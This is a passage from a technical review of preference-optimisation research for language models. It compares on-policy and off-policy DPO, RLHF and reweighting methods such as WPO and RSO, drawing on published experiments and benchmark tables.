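In the first experiment, a Pythia model with about a billion parameters wrote two summaries of each TL;DR post, and a larger Pythia reward model chose the better one. On-policy DPO repeated this for five rounds. The off-policy version trained five times on the pairs from the first round. GPT-5 mini compared each version's summaries with the starting model's. On average over five runs, on-policy DPO improved much more than the off-policy version, which levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through the data.

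The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, apparently with the same design but three rounds or passes. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Training | Batches of labelled pairs | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy, three passes | 1 | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy, after round 1 | 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
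| On-policy, after round 2 | 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy, after round 3 | 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

On-policy DPO finished 4.2 points ahead on the length-adjusted measure, but it used three times as many labels. With one batch each, off-policy DPO was ahead by 1.5 points, because three passes over the same pairs helped more than one. On the unadjusted measure, on-policy DPO needed three batches to overtake off-policy DPO. The experiment shows that more rounds lead to a better final model, but not that on-policy DPO needs fewer labels.

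The effect of fresh responses is also hard to separate from the effect of repeating old ones. REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward scores, reached only 33.9% after five passes over fixed data, compared with 40.8% after a single on-policy round. The first on-policy round samples from the starting model, so the repeated passes may explain much of the gap. An experiment could separate the two effects by sampling new pairs from the *starting* model in every round. It would use as many labels as on-policy DPO and avoid repetition, so only the version of the model that wrote the responses would differ.

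The benefit of on-policy DPO was mostly in the judge's ratings of the answers. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the differences between on-policy and off-policy DPO were small, and neither was consistently better. On-policy DPO scored 77.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 76.5% for off-policy DPO. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, off-policy DPO scored higher, with 57.2% compared with 55.5%.

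### Training on another model's responses

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) made the kind of comparison most relevant to borrowed datasets. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual European model, on pairs of its own responses and, separately, on pairs of responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

Both datasets used the same 20,000 English prompts, translated into six other languages. For each prompt, a model generated 64 responses, which a reward model scored. The winner was the response with the highest score, and the loser was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, so that the responses in every pair differed clearly in quality. The reward model and selection rule were also the same for both datasets.

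The table shows the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on EuroEval, a collection of language and knowledge tests, when it trained on all seven languages together:

| Language | Score before training | Change with its own responses | Change with aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | 47.4 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | 56.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
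| French | 52.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | 56.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The model's own responses gave better results in five languages, and aya-3B's in Danish and Italian. On average, the difference was only 0.2 points. But when the model was trained on one language at a time, its Italian results improved by 3.6 points with its own responses and fell by 0.5 with aya-3B's.

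Across both kinds of training, EuroLLM-9B's own responses raised its score in 10 of 14 cases, while the largest gain from aya-3B's responses was 1.7 points, in Danish. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difference is due to which model wrote the responses rather than their quality.

Zhang and colleagues can't rule out response quality as an explanation for their result. aya-3B scores lower than EuroLLM-9B in every language, by nearly 17 points in Danish, so its best responses were probably worse too. They also sampled EuroLLM-9B at a temperature of 0.7 and aya-3B at 0.1. Temperature controls how much responses vary, and at 0.1 the 64 responses to a prompt tend to be very similar, which leaves less difference between winner and loser for DPO to learn from. Testing a second outside model, as strong as EuroLLM-9B and sampled at the same temperature, would help separate these explanations.

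EuroLLM-9B did much better when trained on aya-3B's responses with DPO than with imitation. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B to imitate the highest-scoring response to each prompt in all seven languages, training on its own responses left its average score unchanged, while training on aya-3B's lowered it by 6.8 points. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so a weaker model's pairs can be useful even if its best responses are bad examples to copy.

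Refreshing the responses during training didn't help in a test on Danish. DPO on a fixed set of EuroLLM-9B's own responses gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the online policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which was separate from the policy. But Kim and colleagues also used separate reward models, and their policies kept improving.

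The two experiments differ in other ways that may matter more. The online runs in Danish generated 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. EuroEval also mostly tests knowledge and language skills, and Kim and colleagues' on-policy training also made little difference to those. Zhang and colleagues describe their online result as only suggestive because it covers one method and one language.

### Which comparisons use equal numbers of labels?

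In these experiments, some labels come from the original judge and others from a reward or preference model that learned from the original judge's labels. Conclusions about data efficiency can depend on which kind we count:

| Comparison | Labels from the original judge | Labels on the training pairs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: on-policy or fixed data | Different judges | More for on-policy | Final quality |
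| Tang and colleagues: online or offline | Equal | More for online | Quality for a given number of original labels |
| Tang and colleagues: original or shuffled order | Equal | Equal | Effect of order alone |
| Tajwar and colleagues: on-policy or offline DPO | Equal | More for on-policy | Quality for a given number of original labels |
| Tajwar and colleagues: fresh or older responses | Equal | Equal | Learning speed per scored response, without DPO |
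| Yan and colleagues: four combinations | Fewer GPT-4 judgements when official solutions win automatically | Probably similar | Final quality |
| Kim and colleagues: several rounds or one dataset | Three or five times as many for on-policy | Three or five times as many for on-policy | Final quality |
| Zhang and colleagues: own or aya-3B's responses | Equal | Equal | Final quality at one dataset size |

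Tang et al. and Tajwar et al. provide the best evidence that on-policy sampling saves expensive labels. Their on-policy methods got better results from the same original labels, but required generating and scoring many more responses. This advantage could disappear if every score from a model counted as a label.

Even a comparison with equal numbers of labels, such as the one between EuroLLM-9B's responses and aya-3B's, does not show how many labels the better source saves, because that depends on how quickly scores rise with more data. If doubling the dataset would add 1 point, the average lead of 0.2 points would equal the gain from about 15% more pairs, but if doubling it would add only 0.1 points, the same lead would equal the gain from using four times as many pairs. Measuring the saving would require training on several dataset sizes from each source and comparing how many labels each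 needs to reach the same score.

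## How can new samples help when no new human labels are collected?

Tang et al. and Tajwar et al. both improved policies using new samples labeled by a model fitted to the old pairs. This is puzzling because such a model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in those pairs and in the network it started from.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, state the puzzle with the data-processing inequality from information theory. Let r\* be the true reward, D the old pairs, r̂ the reward model fitted to them, and L the labels it gives to fresh samples. Mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and each step of processing can only reduce it:

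$$I(r^*;L)\;\le\;I(r^*;\hat r)\;\le\;I(r^*;D)$$

The inequality limits what an ideal learner could find out, but DPO may not use all the information in the pairs. If new samples help, they must do so by helping training use more of that information.

### New samples and new labels

Suppose the old pairs only compare responses A and B, and during training the policy starts to produce C 30% of the time. If a person now compares C with B, the label adds information about how good C is. In online AI feedback, another language model makes the comparison instead. Its label can also add information, because that model learned about good answers from its own training data.

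A reward model fitted to the old pairs also scores C, but it infers that score from A and B, so scoring more samples of C would not make it more accurate. Training on the scores can still help if the reward model's inference about C is better than DPO's.

Unlabelled samples can help to limit the KL divergence, as in HyPO, but they can't show whether C deserves its 30%.

A reward model can bring in outside knowledge if it starts from a different or larger network than the policy. A fair test of how new samples help without new human labels therefore has to start the reward model and the policy from the same network.

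### An earlier comparison of PPO and DPO

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using Tülu 2 13B and five preference datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs. They trained the DPO models directly on the pairs, and the PPO models on newly generated responses scored by a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

PPO had a higher average benchmark score than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7. The differences were larger for some skills. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It was better at coding on every dataset. The safety gain came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores differed by less than a point.

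A larger reward model helped mainly with mathematics. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one fitted to the same UltraFeedback pairs, the policy's GSM8K score rose from 53.0 to 58.0, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger model used no additional labels, so the improvement in mathematics presumably came from what it had learned before it was fitted to those pairs.

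PPO and DPO differ in their loss functions as well as in the responses they train on, so this comparison can't show whether the fresh samples caused PPO's lead.

### When should the two methods agree?

Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same solutions if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward and training fully optimises both. Both methods then fit the same reward to the preference pairs, and DPO's derivation shows that the policy DPO finds directly is optimal for that reward.

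This holds for any dataset, however small or unrepresentative. If the objective includes a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the model can represent the policies that would be best without any restriction on the policy.

The theorem is compatible with the coverage results because, if the data leave out C, many policies are solutions for both methods, and the two methods may reach different ones in training.

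In practice, the two models may also be unable to express the same rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) concludes that how RLHF compares with DPO depends on the type of misspecification, and that the two methods also differ in statistical efficiency. Its experiments used only small models.

### The same loss on old pairs and fresh samples

Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss throughout to isolate the effect of the data. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR summaries. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and were fitted to the same set of about 92,900 preference pairs. For each post, the researchers then sampled 25 summaries from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair.

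They call this online DPO, but the policy generated all its summaries before the new training began, so this is offline training by the definitions used here. The data start out close to on-policy.

GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries of 600 posts with summaries that people had written. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
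|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the old pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the old pairs, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| DPO on scored samples from the starting policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the old pairs, then on scored samples from the resulting policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training on scored samples from the starting policy beat training on the old pairs by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. Running DPO on the old pairs first added another 3 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger one.

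Each fresh pair is also the best and worst of 25 summaries, so the reward model scores the two clearly apart, whereas many of the old pairs may be close calls. Some of the 6 points could come from this selection rather than from who wrote the summaries. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates and scores about 2.3 million summaries.

### Explanations that do not seem sufficient

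Tang and colleagues concluded that feedback on the policy's own responses is intrinsically more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the new samples help, since their labels come from the old pairs. Given a reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling. The samples therefore add no new information, but they may still help in practice, because computing the optimal policy exactly would require checking every possible summary.

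Redundant samples might make the computation easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added scored samples for the posts used in the earlier fine-tuning, which nearly tripled the training set. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The extra samples hardly helped, though the original batch may already have been large enough to provide most of the benefit.

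Another possible explanation is that reward models learn better than policies do from pairs that come from many sources. The TL;DR pairs come from a wide range of models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs sampled only from the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o. If variety were the reason, this change should have reduced the advantage of fresh samples. The policy trained with DPO on the GPT-4o pairs won 56.8% of comparisons, and a further round on scored samples from that policy raised this to 65.2%.

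But scored samples from the *starting* policy reached only 58.8%, so their lead over DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward model only relabels the same kind of samples that GPT-4o had already labelled. The drop still suggests that much of the original lead came from replacing other models' responses with the policy's own.

The remaining candidate is that reward models generalise better than policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how much likelihood each model gave to the labels on held-out pairs, where guessing would score 0.5:

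| Model fitted to the pairs | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| The same without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

These scores depend on confidence as well as accuracy, so an implicit reward that ranked every pair correctly by a tiny margin would also score just above 0.5. The separate reward model was trained with ten times the learning rate of the other two, which could have given it larger margins. But confidence can't fully explain the differences in score, because the models came out in the same order when they had to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, which depends only on their ranking. Swamy and colleagues accept that separate reward models generalise better but say that this doesn't explain why they do.

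### Is judging simpler to learn than generating?

The explanation they favour is a gap between generation and verification, meaning that for many problems an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, someone judging a route through a maze only needs to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone walking the maze needs to know the right direction at every junction.

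A language model faces a similar difficulty because it writes one token at a time. The optimal policy gives each next token a probability of

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference policy might continue after that token.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy opens with "The" or "A" equally often. After "The", one continuation in a thousand has a reward of 5 and the rest have 0. After "A", every continuation has a reward of 0.5. The optimal policy then opens with "The" 41% of the time. If the rare continuation's reward were 8, the optimal policy would open with "The" 71% of the time. A reward model would only have to change its score for that one continuation, but the policy would also have to change the probability of its first word.

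Swamy and colleagues combine this with the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones. The first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward that fits the pairs, and the second computes a policy that is optimal for that reward. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies, which takes more data. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, if the model can represent the policies involved, two-stage RLHF finds the policy in the smaller set that best fits the pairs.

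To check that judging summaries is simple, they varied the size of the reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Larger reward models didn't help a 1.4-billion-parameter policy either. This may not hold for other tasks. On Ivison and colleagues' broader set of benchmarks, choosing among Tülu 2's responses with a 13-billion-parameter reward model improved the average score by 5.8 points, and using a 70-billion-parameter reward model improved it by 10.3.

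### Removing the gap

If fresh samples help because judging a response is easier than generating one, they should stop helping when judging is as hard as generating. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this prediction in two ways.

One test used two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the original pairs. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and another round of training on scored samples raised this only to 23.2%. With full-length summaries, the same procedure had added 9.6 points for a model of this size.

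The other was to make judging harder. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that a person wrote. The reward model didn't have the reference, so to judge accurately it would have needed to store the reference for every post, and a model that could do that could also write the summary. DPO reached 0.354, a further round on scored samples reached 0.352, and a second pass over the old pairs reached 0.358.

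Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations also fit them. Two-word summaries leave far fewer possible responses, so the old pairs probably cover them better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not learn to judge new samples accurately, so the samples it scored would be of little use under almost any explanation. DPO's original pairs were also the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting policy, so DPO already had much of the advantage that fresh samples had provided before.

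### Another reason for poor implicit rewards

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that implicit rewards rank answers poorly because the policy must also learn to generate answers. They prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A policy that starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly could therefore learn to rank all the answers correctly and still produce a correct one at most about once in 45 million attempts.

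They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a Pythia model with a billion parameters generated no valid routes, but its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

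Razin and colleagues instead blame implicit rewards' reliance on particular words. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up scores for individual tokens, and making one word more likely can make its synonyms less likely. The researchers trained models to prefer four phrasings of agreement to four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Separate reward models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. Implicit rewards ranked all the original pairs correctly but only about 2% of the paraphrased ones, much worse than guessing.

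The effect also appears on ordinary data, but it is smaller. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards generally did worse than separate reward models on new chat responses and on paraphrased or translated ones. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject as well as wording.

The policy's own responses often express the same qualities as the preferred responses in the old data, but in different words. A reward model can detect those qualities, and training on its labels then trains the policy to favour them in its own wording. If this is the main reason new samples help, a method that made implicit rewards less sensitive to wording should need fewer of them, even on tasks where judging is much simpler than generating.

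### Coverage or simpler judging?

The coverage account explains the advantage of fresh samples differently. DPO on old pairs does little to control responses outside the data, and fresh samples show which of those responses the policy has started to produce. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but give four reasons why it can't explain everything:

- HyPO penalises the KL divergence on fresh samples and still falls short of full online methods.
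- SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.
- Online methods also win on tasks where staying close to the reference policy matters little.
- Their own experiments used the same DPO loss, with the same penalty, for old pairs and fresh samples.

The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the same DPO penalty has a different effect when the policy itself generates the responses in the data. The HyPO result is more informative. HyPO's fresh samples carry no labels, so a gap in judging ability does not explain why it did better than DPO. HyPO still fell short of full online methods, so reward scores probably add something beyond control over the KL divergence.

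| Change to the experiment | Prediction if coverage is the cause | Prediction if simpler judging is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add unlabelled samples to DPO | Most of the gap closes | No improvement | Part of the gap closes |
| Use old pairs written by the starting policy | Smaller gap | Same gap | 2.0 points instead of 6.4 before DPO, 8.4 instead of 9.6 after it |
| Ask for two-word summaries | Smaller gap | Almost no gap | 1.3 points instead of 9.6 |

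Neither account alone predicts all three results, and both can be true. A cleaner test would keep the number of labels and the difficulty of judging fixed while spreading the old pairs over a wider range of responses. The coverage account predicts that DPO would catch up, while the judging account predicts that it would stay behind.

The two accounts also differ on whether more labels would close the gap. Swamy and colleagues predict that the gap would vanish with unlimited data, because the preference pairs would eventually determine the right policy everywhere. If coverage is the problem, however, more labels on the same few responses would not close it.

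In an earlier version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues reported that the gap between DPO and the two-stage method stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the TL;DR pairs. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they add that the two-stage method requires less data. If each doubling of the dataset improved DPO by 5 points, for example, DPO would need four times as many labels to make up a 10-point gap.

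## When are responses from other models useful, and how should they be used?

Scoring a model's own samples helps only if some of them are good. If a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of answering a prompt well, it needs 100,000 attempts on average to produce one good answer, while a stronger model might write one on the first try. Stored responses from other models may include good answers, and these responses are often already labeled.

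Responses from other models can also be more varied than those of the model being trained. In the example with responses A, B and C, DPO needed about 295 pairs from an even mixture, compared with 820 from the reference policy. But a dataset may consist of mediocre responses that the model being trained would never write, so the benefit depends on the dataset and the model.

### Different tasks favour different sources

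In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the supervised version of Tülu 3. They trained each model either on responses from UltraFeedback's pool of models or on responses the model itself had written before training. Both sets used the same prompts, and the same 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled them.

For Llama, the better source of responses depended on the kind of question in AlpacaEval 2.0. Training on its own responses rather than other models' raised its win rate by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 points on coding, but lowered it by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi suggest that other models' responses help most when people may like many different answers. But AlpacaEval has only 805 questions across all categories, so differences of about 3 points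 within one category could easily be due to chance.

SimpleMix, their proposed method, is ordinary DPO on a dataset in which half of the responses come from the model and half from other models. They tested it on UltraFeedback and on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training data or method | Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 |
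|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Other models' responses | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Model's own responses | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| HyPO | 18.1% | 18.2% | 27.9% | 27.2% |
| SimpleMix | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

Every method trained on the same number of pairs, so SimpleMix's advantage did not come from using more data. Li and Khashabi report that it beat DPO trained on a single data source by an average of 6.03 points, but in their published scores, that is the average for Tülu 3 alone. The average gain is 3.0 points for Llama and 4.5 points across both models.

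Variety alone does not seem to explain the gain. When Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, the win rate fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%. Prompting Llama for different answers lowered the win rate to 21.4%. The reward model also scored the responses lower after both changes.

The SimpleMix paper also tested training on only part of UltraFeedback. Keeping the pairs with the highest total reward generally worked better than keeping those that Llama was most likely to write, those with the largest difference in reward, or those with the least similar responses. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of Llama's own data improved on the basic version of SimpleMix.

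### The better source can change during training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models for two rounds and tried every order of the two sources. The prompts and the other models' responses came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table shows how much one round of DPO changed the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from each starting point:

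| Model | Data in the previous round | Change with other models' responses | Change with its own responses | Share of comparisons its own responses win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Other models' | +0.1 | +12.8 | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own | +2.3 | +10.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr 7B | Other models' | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
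| Zephyr 7B | Its own | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2 | None | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Phi-2 | Other models' | +0.5 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Phi-2 | Its own | +1.5 | +1.3 | 23% |

Llama always gained more from its own responses, while Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters, always did better with other models' responses. Zephyr did better with other models' responses in the first round and with its own after that. Training in that order raised its win rate from 8.1% to 33.3%, while the reverse order raised it to only 22.2%.

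Sun and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which a weak model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later high-quality responses to refine what it has learned. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. Using the Llama responses in the first round raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. Using them in the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on UltraFeedback.

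Part of the benefit of Llama's responses in the second round may have come from their being new to Zephyr, which had already trained on the UltraFeedback responses once.

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing the source before each round:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the model and two from the stored dataset.
2. Have the judge compare each of the model's responses with each of the stored ones, which takes four judgements.
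3. Train on whichever source wins more comparisons.

The last column of the table shows the model's share of the wins. (The published formula gives the dataset's share instead, but that contradicts the paper's algorithm and conclusions.) Across the experiments in the table and others on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source for 14 of 15 starting points, although many of the differences between sources were smaller than 2 points. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses.

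The test takes little work if it uses a sample of the prompts. With 500 prompts, it needs 1,000 new responses and 2,000 judgements. Using all 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts would take 240,000 judgements, several times as many as labelling one new pair per prompt.

### Good winners matter more than bad losers

In these experiments, a change of source also changes the quality of the responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies quality more directly. It uses five responses to each prompt, ranked from best to worst by a reward model, and trains the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B on different combinations. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs:

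| Winner | Loser | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Second best | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Third best | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Fourth best | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

Using the fourth-best response as the winner instead of the best lowered the score by 6 to 11 points, while using the second-best response as the loser instead of the worst lowered it by 1 to 3. A worse winner also narrows the quality gap between the two responses, but the gap seems to matter less than the winner's quality. Widening the gap by changing only the losers raised the score by just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

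These results agree with the paper's Theorem 4.3, which implies that the preferred responses limit what DPO can achieve. Much of the improvement on UltraFeedback did not require comparisons. Fine-tuning Tülu 3 to imitate the best responses gave 35.8%, compared with 36.5% for DPO on the best and worst responses. Imitation would be a worse choice if the other model were weaker, as it was when EuroLLM-9B imitated aya-3B.

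Tang and colleagues' results suggest that high quality is not always enough, and that at least one response in a pair should resemble what the model already writes. One way to ensure this is to add some of the model's own responses as losers. Making 10% of the data on-policy in this way raised Tülu 3's score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the winners were strong, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were weak. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* warns that relying too heavily on the model's own responses can make training unstable, but Li and Khashabi got their best results with a share of 50% and saw no clear relationship between the share and the variation in scores. The best share therefore probably has to be found by experiment.

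### Giving more weight to pairs the model might write

Weighted preference optimization (WPO), introduced in *WPO* (2024), uses stored pairs but gives more weight to those that resemble the model's current output. The idea starts from a thought experiment. Suppose we sampled pairs from the current policy and kept only those that the dataset happens to contain, along with their labels. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to the probability that the policy writes both of its responses. WPO gets the same effect without sampling by multiplying each pair's loss by that probability:

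$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where p_θ is the preference that DPO's implicit reward predicts.

In principle, w is the probability of the whole response. That would make almost all the weights negligible, because a response with a log-probability of −150 is e⁹⁰ times less likely than one with −60. WPO therefore uses the geometric average of the token probabilities. If both responses are 200 tokens long, their weights become e^(−0.75) = 0.47 and e^(−0.3) = 0.74. A pair of responses with the higher weight then counts about 2.5 times as much as a pair with the lower weight.

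WPO also adjusts for the model's uncertainty at each position by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model there. If 100 tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of only 1%, but choosing any of them is typical of the model and doesn't lower the weight.

The weights change as the policy does, but updating them requires no new responses or labels, and DPO already computes the token probabilities they depend on. *WPO* reports gains of up to 5.6 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. A hybrid version adds five responses from the model being trained and one from GPT-4 Turbo for each prompt, which requires more sampling and labelling. The experiments also suggest that it is more important for the rejected responses to come from the model being trained than for the preferred ones to.

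Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got mixed results with WPO. WPO beat DPO on three of four summarisation models, by 1.0 to 3.3 points, but did slightly worse on the fourth. On a chatbot task, it did worse than DPO with both models tested, by 1.5 and 3.1 points. The pairs in these experiments came from the starting model, so reweighting could only correct for the model's changes during training, not for responses from other models.

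WPO can also give too little weight to the responses that make other models' data valuable, because it gives a low weight to any answer the model being trained would rarely write, even an excellent one. Li and Khashabi's filtering experiment shows the risk, since selecting pairs by quality usually worked better than selecting those the model was most likely to write.

### Why exact importance weighting wastes most of the data

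WPO's weights are not true importance weights. Those would also divide by the probability that the original models wrote the responses. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the data mixture μ, the exact weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

With these weights, the expected loss on the stored pairs equals the expected loss on pairs from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues point out that WPO achieves this only if the original model gave every response the same probability.

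In the ideal case, the optimal policy minimises the DPO loss for any mixture, so the correction isn't needed. It could help when the model can't fit all the preferences, by focusing training on the pairs the policy now generates. Ackermann and colleagues prove a similar result for separate reward models. With unlimited data, a weighted reward model becomes the best available one for the current policy's responses, while an unweighted one may not.

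With limited data, a few pairs can dominate the weighted average. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted pairs would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 99 pairs each have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50. The weights add up to 99.5 and their squares to about 2,525, so the effective sample size is 99.5²/2,525, or about 3.9. The weighted average over all 100 pairs is therefore about as noisy as an average over four equally weighted pairs. The heaviest pair accounts for half the total weight, so a mistake in its label could greatly change the result.

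WPO's milder weights reduce the effective sample size far less. If half the pairs contain responses like the more likely one above and half contain responses like the less likely one, 100 pairs have an effective sample size of 85.

Exact weights for text can be much larger than 50. If a policy makes every token in a 48-token summary 20% more likely than the original model did, the summary becomes about 6,300 times as likely, and a pair of such summaries gets a weight of about 40 million. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest possible weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight rose from 1 to 50, keeping the same bound would therefore take 2,500 times as many labeled pairs.

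To avoid this, they raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This turns a weight of 50 into 1.004 and a weight of 40 million into 1.018. The correction almost disappears, so it is unlikely to account for most of their method's success.

Their ablation supports this doubt. On summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy, as their method does, gave 67.5% with the original reward model. Also retraining the reward model once with weights gave only 68.6%. A second retraining increased the win rate to 71.7%, but each of these figures comes from a single run.

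Exact weighting also requires the probability of each response under the model that generated it, so it can't be used on datasets like UltraFeedback that include responses from closed models.

Even perfect weights would not help with a response that is missing from the data, because there is no pair to apply them to. The earlier example with C missing shows that DPO can still change the probability of such a response, but the change does not depend on how good the response is. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* states instead that DPO leaves this probability unchanged.

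### Sampling towards the optimal policy

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, use old comparisons differently. Their method, RSO, learns a reward model from other models' responses and then replaces those responses with new ones from the model being trained. It aims to sample them as if they came from the optimal policy:

1. Fit a reward model to the old preference pairs.
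2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and score them.
3. Keep each response with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score and r_max is the highest score among the responses not yet kept. Stop after keeping eight.
4. Pair the kept responses, label the pairs with the reward model, and train on them.

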